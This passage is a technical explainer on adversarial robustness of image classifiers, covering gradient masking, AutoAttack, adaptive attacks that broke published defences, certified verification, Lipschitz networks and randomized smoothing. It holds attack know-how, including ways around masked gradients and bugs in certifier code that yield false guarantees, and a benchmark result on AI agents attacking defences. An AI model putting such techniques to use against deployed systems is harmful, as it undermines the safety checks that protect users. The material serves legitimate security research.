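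$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{M^{b}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $M$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, and it shrinks as the generated pictures become more like real ones. Even with perfect generated pictures, the fitted law predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, around a billion times as many as the record network used. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time.

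They then examined the missing 10%. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labeled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best network. Assuming people would label all the other attacked pictures correctly, average human accuracy is 90.5%, almost exactly where the law levels off. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had left no clear object or had produced a convincing picture of something else. Without those, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%.

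Three colleagues are a small sample, and the close match between the two 90% figures may be partly luck. But the invalid pictures matter for the trade-off, because an attack at 8/255 can sometimes change what a picture shows, and a perfect score on those pictures is the wrong goal. The billion-fold figure is also specific to one training recipe. Huang and colleagues' extra term improved robust accuracy without more pictures, so better methods can presumably shift the curve.

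Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report a later result that is higher than the leaderboard's best. It is 74.97%, for a vision transformer, a type of network that splits a picture into patches and learns which ones to relate to each other. RobustBench doesn't list this network, and Huang and colleagues give 71.31% under AutoAttack for a transformer of the same size from the same paper. The two figures may come from different versions of the network. Results for transformers also need care because *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* finds that very small numbers inside a transformer can round to zero, which weakens gradient-based attacks and makes the network look more robust than it is.

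### Misleading gradients

That rounding problem is one case of *gradient masking*, in which a defence spoils the gradient that attacks rely on and leaves the failures themselves in place. The attack stalls, and the network appears robust. The 2018 paper *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner) describes the main ways this happens and a way around each:

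| Problem | Typical cause | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step with no useful slope, such as rounding the pixel values | Run the real step forwards, but use a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient |
| Stochastic gradients | Random noise or resizing at every prediction | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | Very long chains of computation | Rewrite the calculation in an equivalent form with usable gradients |

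The paper also lists signs that an attack has probably failed for reasons unrelated to robustness: a multi-step attack does worse than a one-step attack, an attacker who has the weights does worse than one who lacks them, or accuracy stays above zero even with no limit on the changes. Attacks that use no gradients are a useful extra check, and *REGroup* (2020), a proposed defence, ran three of them to rule out gradient masking.

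### AutoAttack

Before 2020, researchers usually chose the attack and its settings for testing their own defence, and a poor choice made the defence look better. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack to remove that choice. They introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks, and a picture counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

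- projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself
- the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR)
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches the boundary
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps whatever helps, using only the network's outputs

The DLR loss deals with a simple form of masking. If a network's scores are all multiplied by a large number, its predictions stay the same, but the confidence in the top class rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. Write $z_y$ for the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the largest and third-largest scores. The loss is

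$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Multiplying every score by the same factor leaves this ratio unchanged.

Croce and Hein ran the four attacks in 49 tests of published defences. In 45 of them, the DLR search alone found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and Square Attack alone did so in 17. Each of the four attacks failed badly in at least one test, which is a good argument for running them all. In the worst case, the cross-entropy search overstated robust accuracy by 89 points compared with the best attack, Square Attack by 70 and the DLR search by just under 12. In each of nine tests of defences that use randomness, AutoAttack found a robust accuracy below the published figure, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

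AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' method only slightly. RobustBench lists it at 44.0%, compared with the 45.8% they measured using 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Some other entries have standard accuracies around 90% but robust accuracies at or near zero.

### Attacks built for one defence

AutoAttack runs the same way on every network, so a defence can still defeat it by accident. *MeanSparse* (2024) is a recent case. It modifies an adversarially trained network by replacing any internal value close to its average over the training data with that average. This is supposed to block small harmful variations, but it also makes the output flat in that range, so the gradient there is zero. Added to Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, it seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3%. An attack that used a smooth approximation of the flat part reduced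 the figure to 73.1%, below that of the original network. RobustBench likewise cut the CIFAR-100 figure from 44.8% to 42.3%. Bunzel's comparison still lists the modified network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%.

In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design the attack. They identify which part of the defence stops the standard attack, change the loss or the gradient calculation to get past it, and repeat this until further changes don't help. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) recommends testing every new defence with adaptive attacks, because many published evaluations assume an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

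Bai and colleagues' experiment shows how much that assumption can matter. When they reset the inserted pixels to their original values after the attack, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0% to 86%. The attack had relied on changes to the inserted pixels, which the reset undid. An attacker who knew about the reset would change only the real pixels. The same accuracy in a paper about a new defence would look like a record, but Bai and colleagues used the reset to locate the weakness and did not claim it as a secure defence.

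Random defences often fail once the attacker averages over the randomness. Huang and colleagues re-tested a classifier that reads its features from a diffusion model and adds fresh noise at every prediction. Its published robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.0%, but this fell to 17.3% when the attack averaged gradients over the noise. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation at prediction time, because adaptive attacks often break them.

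"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network and combines them into one answer. It had withstood several leading attacks, with a robust accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That would have been a strong result, though below the leaderboard's best. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the randomness and the way of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking. Standard adaptive techniques reduced the robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

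The first version of the re-evaluation also needed correcting, because a bug had produced changes ten times larger than the limit allowed. The corrected version also includes results from a second team that had tested the defence separately. Errors like this are much easier to catch in an attack than in a defence, because anyone can measure whether the altered pictures stay within the limit.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than thirty published defences have failed under later analysis. These include detectors, which try to flag attacked inputs rather than classify them correctly. Many other defences have probably never had a serious independent test. The team collected 211 papers with public code but could get the defences from only 46 to run. The main obstacles were outdated software and missing instructions.

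Researchers wanted the defences' code so that they could test whether AI agents could carry out the attacks. One agent succeeded on 75% of 24 defences rewritten as clear teaching exercises, but on only 13% of those in original research code. The best agent on the original code reached 21%. These results are from March 2025. The leading models are now far more capable, so adaptive testing may already need much less expert time.

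## Proofs that no allowed change alters the prediction

A *certificate* is a proof that no change in the perturbation set alters the network's prediction for a given input. A better attack may lower a measured robust accuracy, but it cannot overturn a certificate. A network's *certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, since some robust inputs may lack a certificate.

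Three main methods produce certificates. A verifier analyses a trained network mathematically. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a built-in limit on how fast its scores can change as the input changes. Randomized smoothing replaces the network's answer with a vote among its answers on noisy copies of the input.

### Interval bounds

Many networks use the ReLU as their non-linear function. It passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \max(a, 0)$. Here is a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

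$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 1$$

Suppose it answers "cat" when $y$ is positive. At the input $(1, 0)$ both ReLUs output 1, so $y = 1$. The attacker may change each input by up to $\varepsilon$. *Interval bound propagation* sends the whole range of allowed inputs through the network, one operation at a time, and keeps only the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take:

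| Quantity | Range for ε = 0.1 | Range for ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| $x_2$ | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| $y$ | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 2.2 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the lower bound of 0.6 proves that every allowed input is still classified as "cat". With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the lower bound is negative and the proof fails, although $y$ never falls below 0.4. The bound is too low because the calculation assumes that both ReLUs can reach their minimum of 0.4 on the same input, but the first reaches it only if $x_2 = 0.3$ and the second only if $x_2 = -0.3$.

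A failed proof of this kind doesn't mean an adversarial example exists. For this network, interval bounds prove the prediction safe up to $\varepsilon = 0.25$, but it is actually safe up to 0.5. In a deep network the overestimation builds up from layer to layer, and the final ranges are often too wide to prove anything.

### Tighter relaxations and branch and bound

A verifier can get a tighter bound by writing each hidden value as a linear expression in the inputs. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ both ReLUs receive only positive numbers, so each outputs its input unchanged. When the two expressions are added, the $x_2$ terms cancel, which gives $y = 2x_1 - 1$ and a lower bound of exactly 0.4.

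This stops being exact when a ReLU's input may be either negative or positive, because the function then has a bend inside the range. Verifiers enclose the bend between two straight lines, which is called a linear relaxation. If the input $a$ can lie anywhere from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha a \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(a) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(a - l)}{u - l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The verifier can adjust the slopes by gradient ascent to get the tightest final bound.

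For example, the same network gives $y = -1$ at the input $(0, 0)$, so the answer is "not cat". With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, both ReLU inputs range from −0.8 to 0.8, and interval bounds give $y \le 0.6$. The upper line for each ReLU is $(a + 0.8)/2$, and the two lines add up to $x_1 + 0.8$, so the relaxation gives $y \le 0.2$. This bound is tighter but still doesn't prove that the answer stays "not cat", even though the true maximum is −0.2.

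*Branch and bound* closes the gap by splitting the problem at the bends:

1. If $x_1 \le x_2$, the first ReLU outputs zero. The relaxation of the other one then gives $y \le -0.2$, and this case is finished.
2. If $x_1 > x_2$, the first ReLU passes its input on. The bound is still 0.2, so the verifier splits again on the sign of $x_1 + x_2$.
3. In both of the new cases every ReLU is linear, and $y \le -0.2$ in each.

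Every case ends with a negative $y$, so the prediction is certified. If one of the fully split cases had allowed a positive $y$, the verifier would have found a real adversarial example. A verifier is *complete* if it always settles the question given enough time. Interval bounds and relaxations alone are *incomplete* because they may end without an answer.

With $k$ bends inside the range, there can be $2^k$ cases. Brau and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Guy Katz's team that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means every known method for it can take exponential time in the worst case.

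One of those problems is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". If true is 1 and false is 0, this clause fails only when $A = 0$, $B = 0$ and $C = 1$. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(C - A - B)$ outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. A network can sum one such unit per clause, plus two units per variable that detect values strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the total ever reaches zero could therefore solve the logic problem quickly too.

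Worst-case hardness doesn't determine how long a typical network takes to verify. In practice, that depends on how many ReLUs have a bend inside the range, and this number depends partly on how the function is written as a network. A tool called ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify by increasing the number of such ReLUs while keeping the function exactly the same.

### What verifiers can handle

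Since 2020, developers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the latest round. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry, which ran a projected-gradient attack and then tried relaxations without splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. It competed on fewer problem sets, but the comparison still suggests that attacks find most failures with little computation and that the more complex methods help mainly with proofs.

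Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 16 main problem sets. The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 24 sets. Vibecheck came second that year and settled 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used an AI coding agent to write it over two months.

Most of the networks behind the 94% success rate are small, so it is weak evidence that verification is nearly solved. Almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 weights. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and a standard accuracy of about 60%, and the limit on changes is only 1/255. One photograph classifier has 138 million weights, but it accounts for only 18 problems, some of which let the attacker change only one pixel.

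A verifier can also measure how much change each image tolerates by repeating the test with different limits. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, did this for 12 networks that classify handwritten digits. For 11 of them, the largest provably safe limit roughly followed a log-normal distribution, in which a few images tolerate far larger changes than most. For some CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, complete verification required too much computation to give precise results.

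The certified accuracies below come from the competition report. Konstantin Kaulen trained the networks and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network and L-infinity limit | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
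| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Kaulen used *certified training*, which makes a network easier to verify. Adversarial training lowers only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas interval bounds can supply an upper bound: take the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class, and compute the loss from those. The method used here mixes the two,

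$$(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \kappa\,L_{\text{interval}},$$

with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1.

At 8/255, the certified accuracy of 35.5% is less than half the 73.7% robust accuracy of the leading adversarially trained network. The verifier left only 1.3% of the images unsettled, so even perfect proofs would raise the certified accuracy to at most 36.8%. Most of the loss occurs in training, where the need for provable bounds produces a much less accurate network. The certified networks also have only seven layers, which may lower their accuracy further. The 73.7% network is probably far too large to verify.

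At 2/255, the wider network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the narrower one's, but the wider network may well be more robust. If all the unsettled images were robust, its robust accuracy would be 74.6%, against at most 72.6% for the narrower network. Determining which is more robust would require more computing time.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

The search is unnecessary if the network comes with a known limit on how quickly its scores can change. Let $F(x)$ be the list of scores for an input $x$. The network is *$L$-Lipschitz* if the scores never move more than $L$ times as far as the input:

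$$\lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x) \rVert_2 \;\le\; L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

The certificate follows from this in a few lines. Call the winning score $F_A$ and the runner-up $F_B$. The *margin* is $M = F_A(x) - F_B(x)$. If a change $\delta$ to the input moves the two scores by $d_A$ and $d_B$, the margin changes by $d_A - d_B$, and

$$|d_A - d_B| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{d_A^2 + d_B^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2.$$

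The factor $\sqrt{2}$ covers the worst case, in which the winner falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount. The same bound holds for every other class, and those start further behind. So the prediction cannot change while

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \;<\; \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

A large margin on its own guarantees little. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary ResNet-56 with a 1-Lipschitz network on one CIFAR-10 picture. ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but an L2 change of about 0.07 is enough to reduce it to zero, which implies that its $L$ is at least 100. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of 0.34. Its prediction is therefore safe over more than three times the distance, even though its margin is 30 times smaller.

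Most ordinary networks have a Lipschitz constant, but finding a useful value for it is hard. The constants of successive layers multiply, so 20 layers that can each double a distance give a bound of about a million, which may be far above the true value. Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks instead keep every layer's constant at 1, so the product is 1 at any depth. They favour orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A matrix that shrinks vectors also keeps the constant from exceeding 1, but it shrinks the margins too.

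The designer can penalise weight matrices that are not orthogonal, compute orthogonal matrices from unrestricted ones, or use training steps that keep the matrices orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) took the last option and scaled it to two billion weights, where earlier networks mostly had fewer than 100 million. Training steps in large networks are small, so a few matrix multiplications approximate each orthogonal update well enough, and an occasional exact correction removes the accumulated error.

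LipNeXt also replaces convolution, the operation by which image networks combine neighbouring pixels. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with the image edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore combines neighbouring pixels by shifting some of its channels by one position. Removing the shifts reduced the standard accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 85.0% to 62.2%. The attention layers of ordinary transformers could not replace convolution here, because they have no finite Lipschitz constant.

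A network built this way can still have tiny margins, so the training loss also has to reward margins above $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$. The largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 has 512 million weights and was trained partly on generated images. Its standard accuracy is 92.7%, and its certified accuracy is 81.7% at an L2 radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

These radii allow much smaller changes than a direct comparison with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 suggests. An L2 radius of 36/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by only about 0.65 of a brightness level each. The ball of radius 108/255 contains every L-infinity change up to 1.95/255, so the 55.8% also holds for that limit. This makes it comparable with the 66.0% that the best network in the table above reached at 2/255 with hours of search. The Lipschitz-bounded network is about ten points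 behind in that comparison, but it is nine points more accurate on unaltered pictures and its certificates take almost no computation.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works on networks of any size and needs no access to their internals. It builds a smoothed classifier $g$ from any base classifier $f$. For a picture $x$, $g$ returns the class that $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every pixel value.

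Nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them by sampling:

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies of $x$ with $f$ and pick the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify a much larger, fresh batch and count how often the candidate comes up.
3. From the count, compute a value $p_A$ that the candidate's true probability exceeds with high confidence, such as 99.9%.
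4. If $p_A$ is above one half, return the candidate with its certified radius. If not, decline to answer.

The radius comes from a theorem of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. If the top class has a probability of at least $p_A$ under the noise and every other class has at most $p_B$, then $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within an L2 distance of

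$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.64.

To see why it works, suppose there are two classes and the attacker moves the picture by $\delta$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues looked for the base classifier that would lose the most votes from this move while still giving the top class 90% of them at the start. It turns out to be a linear one, with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier the top class keeps a share of

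$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, this probability is 75% after a move of 0.3 and falls to 50% at 0.64, where the guarantee ends. The probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the network might be that linear classifier.

Ford and colleagues applied the two-class formula, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, to ordinary networks, where it gave only a rough estimate. For the smoothed classifier, it gives a proven bound. This certificate covers only $g$, not $f$, so anyone who wants its protection must run the vote for every prediction. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing itself imposes a Lipschitz bound, because applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to each class probability gives scores that are $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz for any base network.

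More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at radius 0.5 with $\sigma = 0.25$ and a standard accuracy of 67%. At radius 3 they needed $\sigma = 1$ and certified 12%, with a standard accuracy of 44%. Newer versions use a diffusion model to remove the noise before passing the picture to an ordinary classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used a classifier that is right on 88.6% of unaltered ImageNet pictures. With smoothing, the paper's best variant had an accuracy of 70% at the lowest noise level and 48% at the highest.

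Sampling also limits the radius. With 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote proves only that $p_A$ is above 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$. The results for handwritten digits in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) are consistent with this limit, which is about 0.95 when $\sigma = 0.25$. At that noise level, plain smoothing certified 69% of the digits at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1.

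### Cost, guarantee and accuracy

| Route | Work for one certificate | Guarantee | Certified accuracy (standard accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verification | Up to 1,000 seconds or more, sometimes with no answer | Holds for every allowed change | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255: 66.0% (83.5%) |
| Lipschitz-bounded network (LipNeXt) | One run of the network | Holds for every allowed change | CIFAR-10, L2 36/255: 81.7% (92.7%); ImageNet, L2 1: 22.4% (41.0%) |
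| Randomized smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | Thousands to tens of thousands of runs, or more | Holds except with a small chosen probability | ImageNet, L2 1: 37% (57%) |

On CIFAR-10 at small perturbation radii, Lipschitz-bounded networks now look like the best choice for most purposes. They are nearly as accurate on unaltered images as adversarially trained networks, and certifying a prediction takes a single run of the network.

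On ImageNet, by contrast, the 2019 smoothing result at an L2 radius of 1 is still almost 15 points ahead of the two-billion-weight LipNeXt, although LipNeXt improved on the previous Lipschitz-bounded result by eight points. At the smaller radius of 36/255, a second LipNeXt network, trained for that radius, has a certified accuracy of 41.2% and a standard accuracy of 57.0%. Neither method comes close to covering the L-infinity limit of 4/255 that adversarial training uses on ImageNet. To cover that limit on a picture with 150,528 values, an L2 certificate would need a radius of about 6.

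Hu and colleagues object that smoothing can certify a picture wrongly. The error rate is usually below 0.1%, which they consider too high for security-critical uses. This objection seems weaker than it sounds, because users can choose the rate. When the vote is unanimous, lowering the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many noisy copies for the same radius. The amount of computation the vote requires is a more serious objection. It has limited most published evaluations to 1,000 test images or fewer, and a car or a malware scanner can hardly run a large network thousands of times for each decision.

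### Stability and correctness

A certificate proves that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network classifies a truck as a cat with high confidence, the certificate guarantees that it will still classify the truck as a cat after any allowed change. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but it can be measured only on labeled test images, not on the unlabeled images the network receives in use.

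An attacker can alter a picture so that a smoothed classifier gives it the wrong label and certifies that label. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) rates such an attack by the radius around the altered picture within which the smoothing procedure certifies the wrong class, and a larger radius means a better attack. Any system that accepts inputs because they have certificates could therefore accept these pictures.

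A certificate is still useful for a picture that may have been attacked. If the picture has a certified radius of $\varepsilon$ and the attacker moved it by no more than $\varepsilon$, the original picture lies inside the certified region and gets the same label, so the attack did not change the prediction. If an altered picture has a certified wrong label, either the network already misclassified the original or the attacker moved it further than the threat model allows.

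A certificate covers only the changes in its perturbation set. A set defined by a small L2 radius leaves out stickers and rotations. Researchers can define other sets, and the verification competition includes some. One of its benchmarks covers every view from a camera that moves slightly inside a room, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far smaller than the movements of a robot's camera in ordinary use. Another covers the images that a generative network produces when it shears a handwritten digit, so how well the proof applies to real shearing depends on how accurately the network represents it. Text needs a different kind of set because words, unlike pixel values, cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts.

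### Faults in the software

A bug in a certifier's code can produce false guarantees even when the mathematics behind it is correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) describe such a bug in the published code of an earlier method for Lipschitz-bounded networks. They trained an unprotected digit classifier with a standard accuracy of 98.45%. Then they repeatedly halved all the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The bug made the code compute far too small a Lipschitz constant for layers with small weights, and the code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so the true robust accuracy was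 at most about 13%.

This attack requires control over the weights, but many people download networks that strangers have trained. To exploit a second bug, an attacker only had to choose the input. The code certified any input for which all the scores were equal, at any radius, and an attacker with access to the weights could find such inputs by gradient descent. A third bug, caused by rounding, made networks with tiny weights appear to have a Lipschitz constant of zero.

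A more basic problem is that such programs usually estimate $L$ for a layer by a method that can give too small a value. This method, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix and its transpose, and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. For example, a matrix that doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second alone has a true constant of 2. Starting from $(1, 1)$, the successive estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997. They approach 2 from below, so stopping early gives too small an $L$ and too large a certified radius. Gram iteration approaches from above, giving 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001 for the same matrix, so stopping early only makes the certified radius smaller than necessary.

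Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and proved the code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. On a digit classifier trained for the purpose, it certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, almost the same as the unverified code's 95.76%. But it can handle only networks made of fully connected layers with no constant terms. On CIFAR-10, the verified certifier reached a certified accuracy of only 35.95% at radius 0.141 (the 36/255 used for LipNeXt), and took hours to compute the Lipschitz bounds.

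The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step, so rounding still poses some risk. Brau and colleagues raise the same concern about LipNeXt, which trains in a low-precision number format to save time.

Verifiers can also give wrong answers. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded one from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 from another tool. These counts include missing counterexamples, so not all of them are false proofs. But a false proof is detected only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. To address this, one problem set contains counterexamples hidden where projected gradient descent has difficulty finding them, and another consists of logic puzzles with known answers. In the longer term, the organisers want to require each verifier to output its proof so that a separate program can check it.

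## Measures between the average and the worst case

A single harmful change in the perturbation set rules out a certificate, however unlikely that change is. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that many systems need a less strict test. A network that recognises objects in front of a self-driving car will almost certainly fail on some slightly altered input, and it is probably too large to verify. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell, and it helps to know how common the failures are. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) make a similar case in *Robustness of Neural Networks* for networks whose inputs come from ordinary use rather than from an adversary.

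### One list of losses

Suppose a picture has only ten allowed changes, all equally likely, and a network with two classes has these losses on them:

0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 1.5, 5.0

| Summary of the list | Value |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.8 |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 3.25 |
| Maximum | 5.0 |

With two classes, a cross-entropy loss above 0.69 means the network's confidence in the correct class is below one half, so it is wrong on two of the ten changes.

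*Probabilistic robustness* tolerates a small share of failures. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, choose a distribution $r$ over the perturbation set, usually the uniform one, and a tolerance $\rho$. A network with predicted label $h$ passes on a picture if

$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}\big[h(x+\delta)\neq y\big] \le \rho.$$

The network above passes at $\rho = 0.2$ and fails at $\rho = 0.1$.

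*Conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance, is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of cases. It is 3.25 in the table for $\rho = 0.2$. It depends on both how common and how bad the failures are. If the largest loss were 50 instead of 5, the network would pass and fail at the same tolerances, but this mean would rise to 25.75. At $\rho = 1$ the measure equals the average, and as $\rho$ shrinks it approaches the maximum.

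*Distributionally robust optimisation* drops the assumption that anyone knows the probabilities. The designer picks a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions and trains for the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

How strict this measure is depends on the set $\mathcal{Q}$. Suppose $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution that gives each of the ten changes at most 50% of the weight. The worst distribution then puts half its weight on each of the two largest losses, and the result is again 3.25. Conditional value at risk can always be written in this form, with each change's weight capped at $1/\rho$ times its original probability. Without a cap, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the largest loss, and the result is 5.0.

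Tail measures can miss a rare, severe loss that an attacker could exploit. Suppose there are a million equally likely changes to an input, one with a loss of 5.0 and the rest with a loss of 0.1. The average loss is 0.100005 and the mean of the worst 1% is about 0.1005, so both look harmless. But an attacker who can find the one bad change causes a loss of 5.0 every time.

### Training for the tail

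Robey and colleagues train networks to have a low conditional value at risk, which they compute from the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \min_\alpha\Big\{\alpha + \tfrac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For the list of ten losses, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives $0.5 + 0.55/0.2 = 3.25$. During training, the computer draws random changes to each picture and adjusts $\alpha$ until roughly a fraction $\rho$ of the losses exceed it. It then updates the weights using only those losses. This takes considerably less computation than adversarial training.

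The results below are for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The third column gives the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly under at least 99% of random changes.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Correct under 99% of random changes | Accuracy under projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues' method) | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
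| Tail mean (Robey and colleagues) | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Training on the tail mean gave the best probabilistic robustness with almost no loss of standard accuracy, but it gave no protection against the attack. On handwritten digits, tail-mean training and adversarial training were within 0.2 points of each other in the 99% column, but their accuracies under attack were 26% and 94%, respectively.

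Robey and colleagues also prove a result about an artificial problem with two Gaussian classes. For any tolerance above zero, the accuracy that a classifier must give up to be probabilistically robust shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. At a tolerance of exactly zero it does not shrink. They conclude that the worst-case requirement is overly conservative. But in high dimensions random changes rarely cross even a nearby flat boundary, as Sutton and colleagues proved, so a positive tolerance may ask for very little. For a CIFAR-10 picture with an L2 ball as its perturbation set, the shares are:

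| Distance to the boundary, as a share of the ball's radius | Share of the ball on the wrong side |
|---|---|
| 4.2% | 1% |
| About 11% | One in a billion |
| 30% | Less than $10^{-63}$ |

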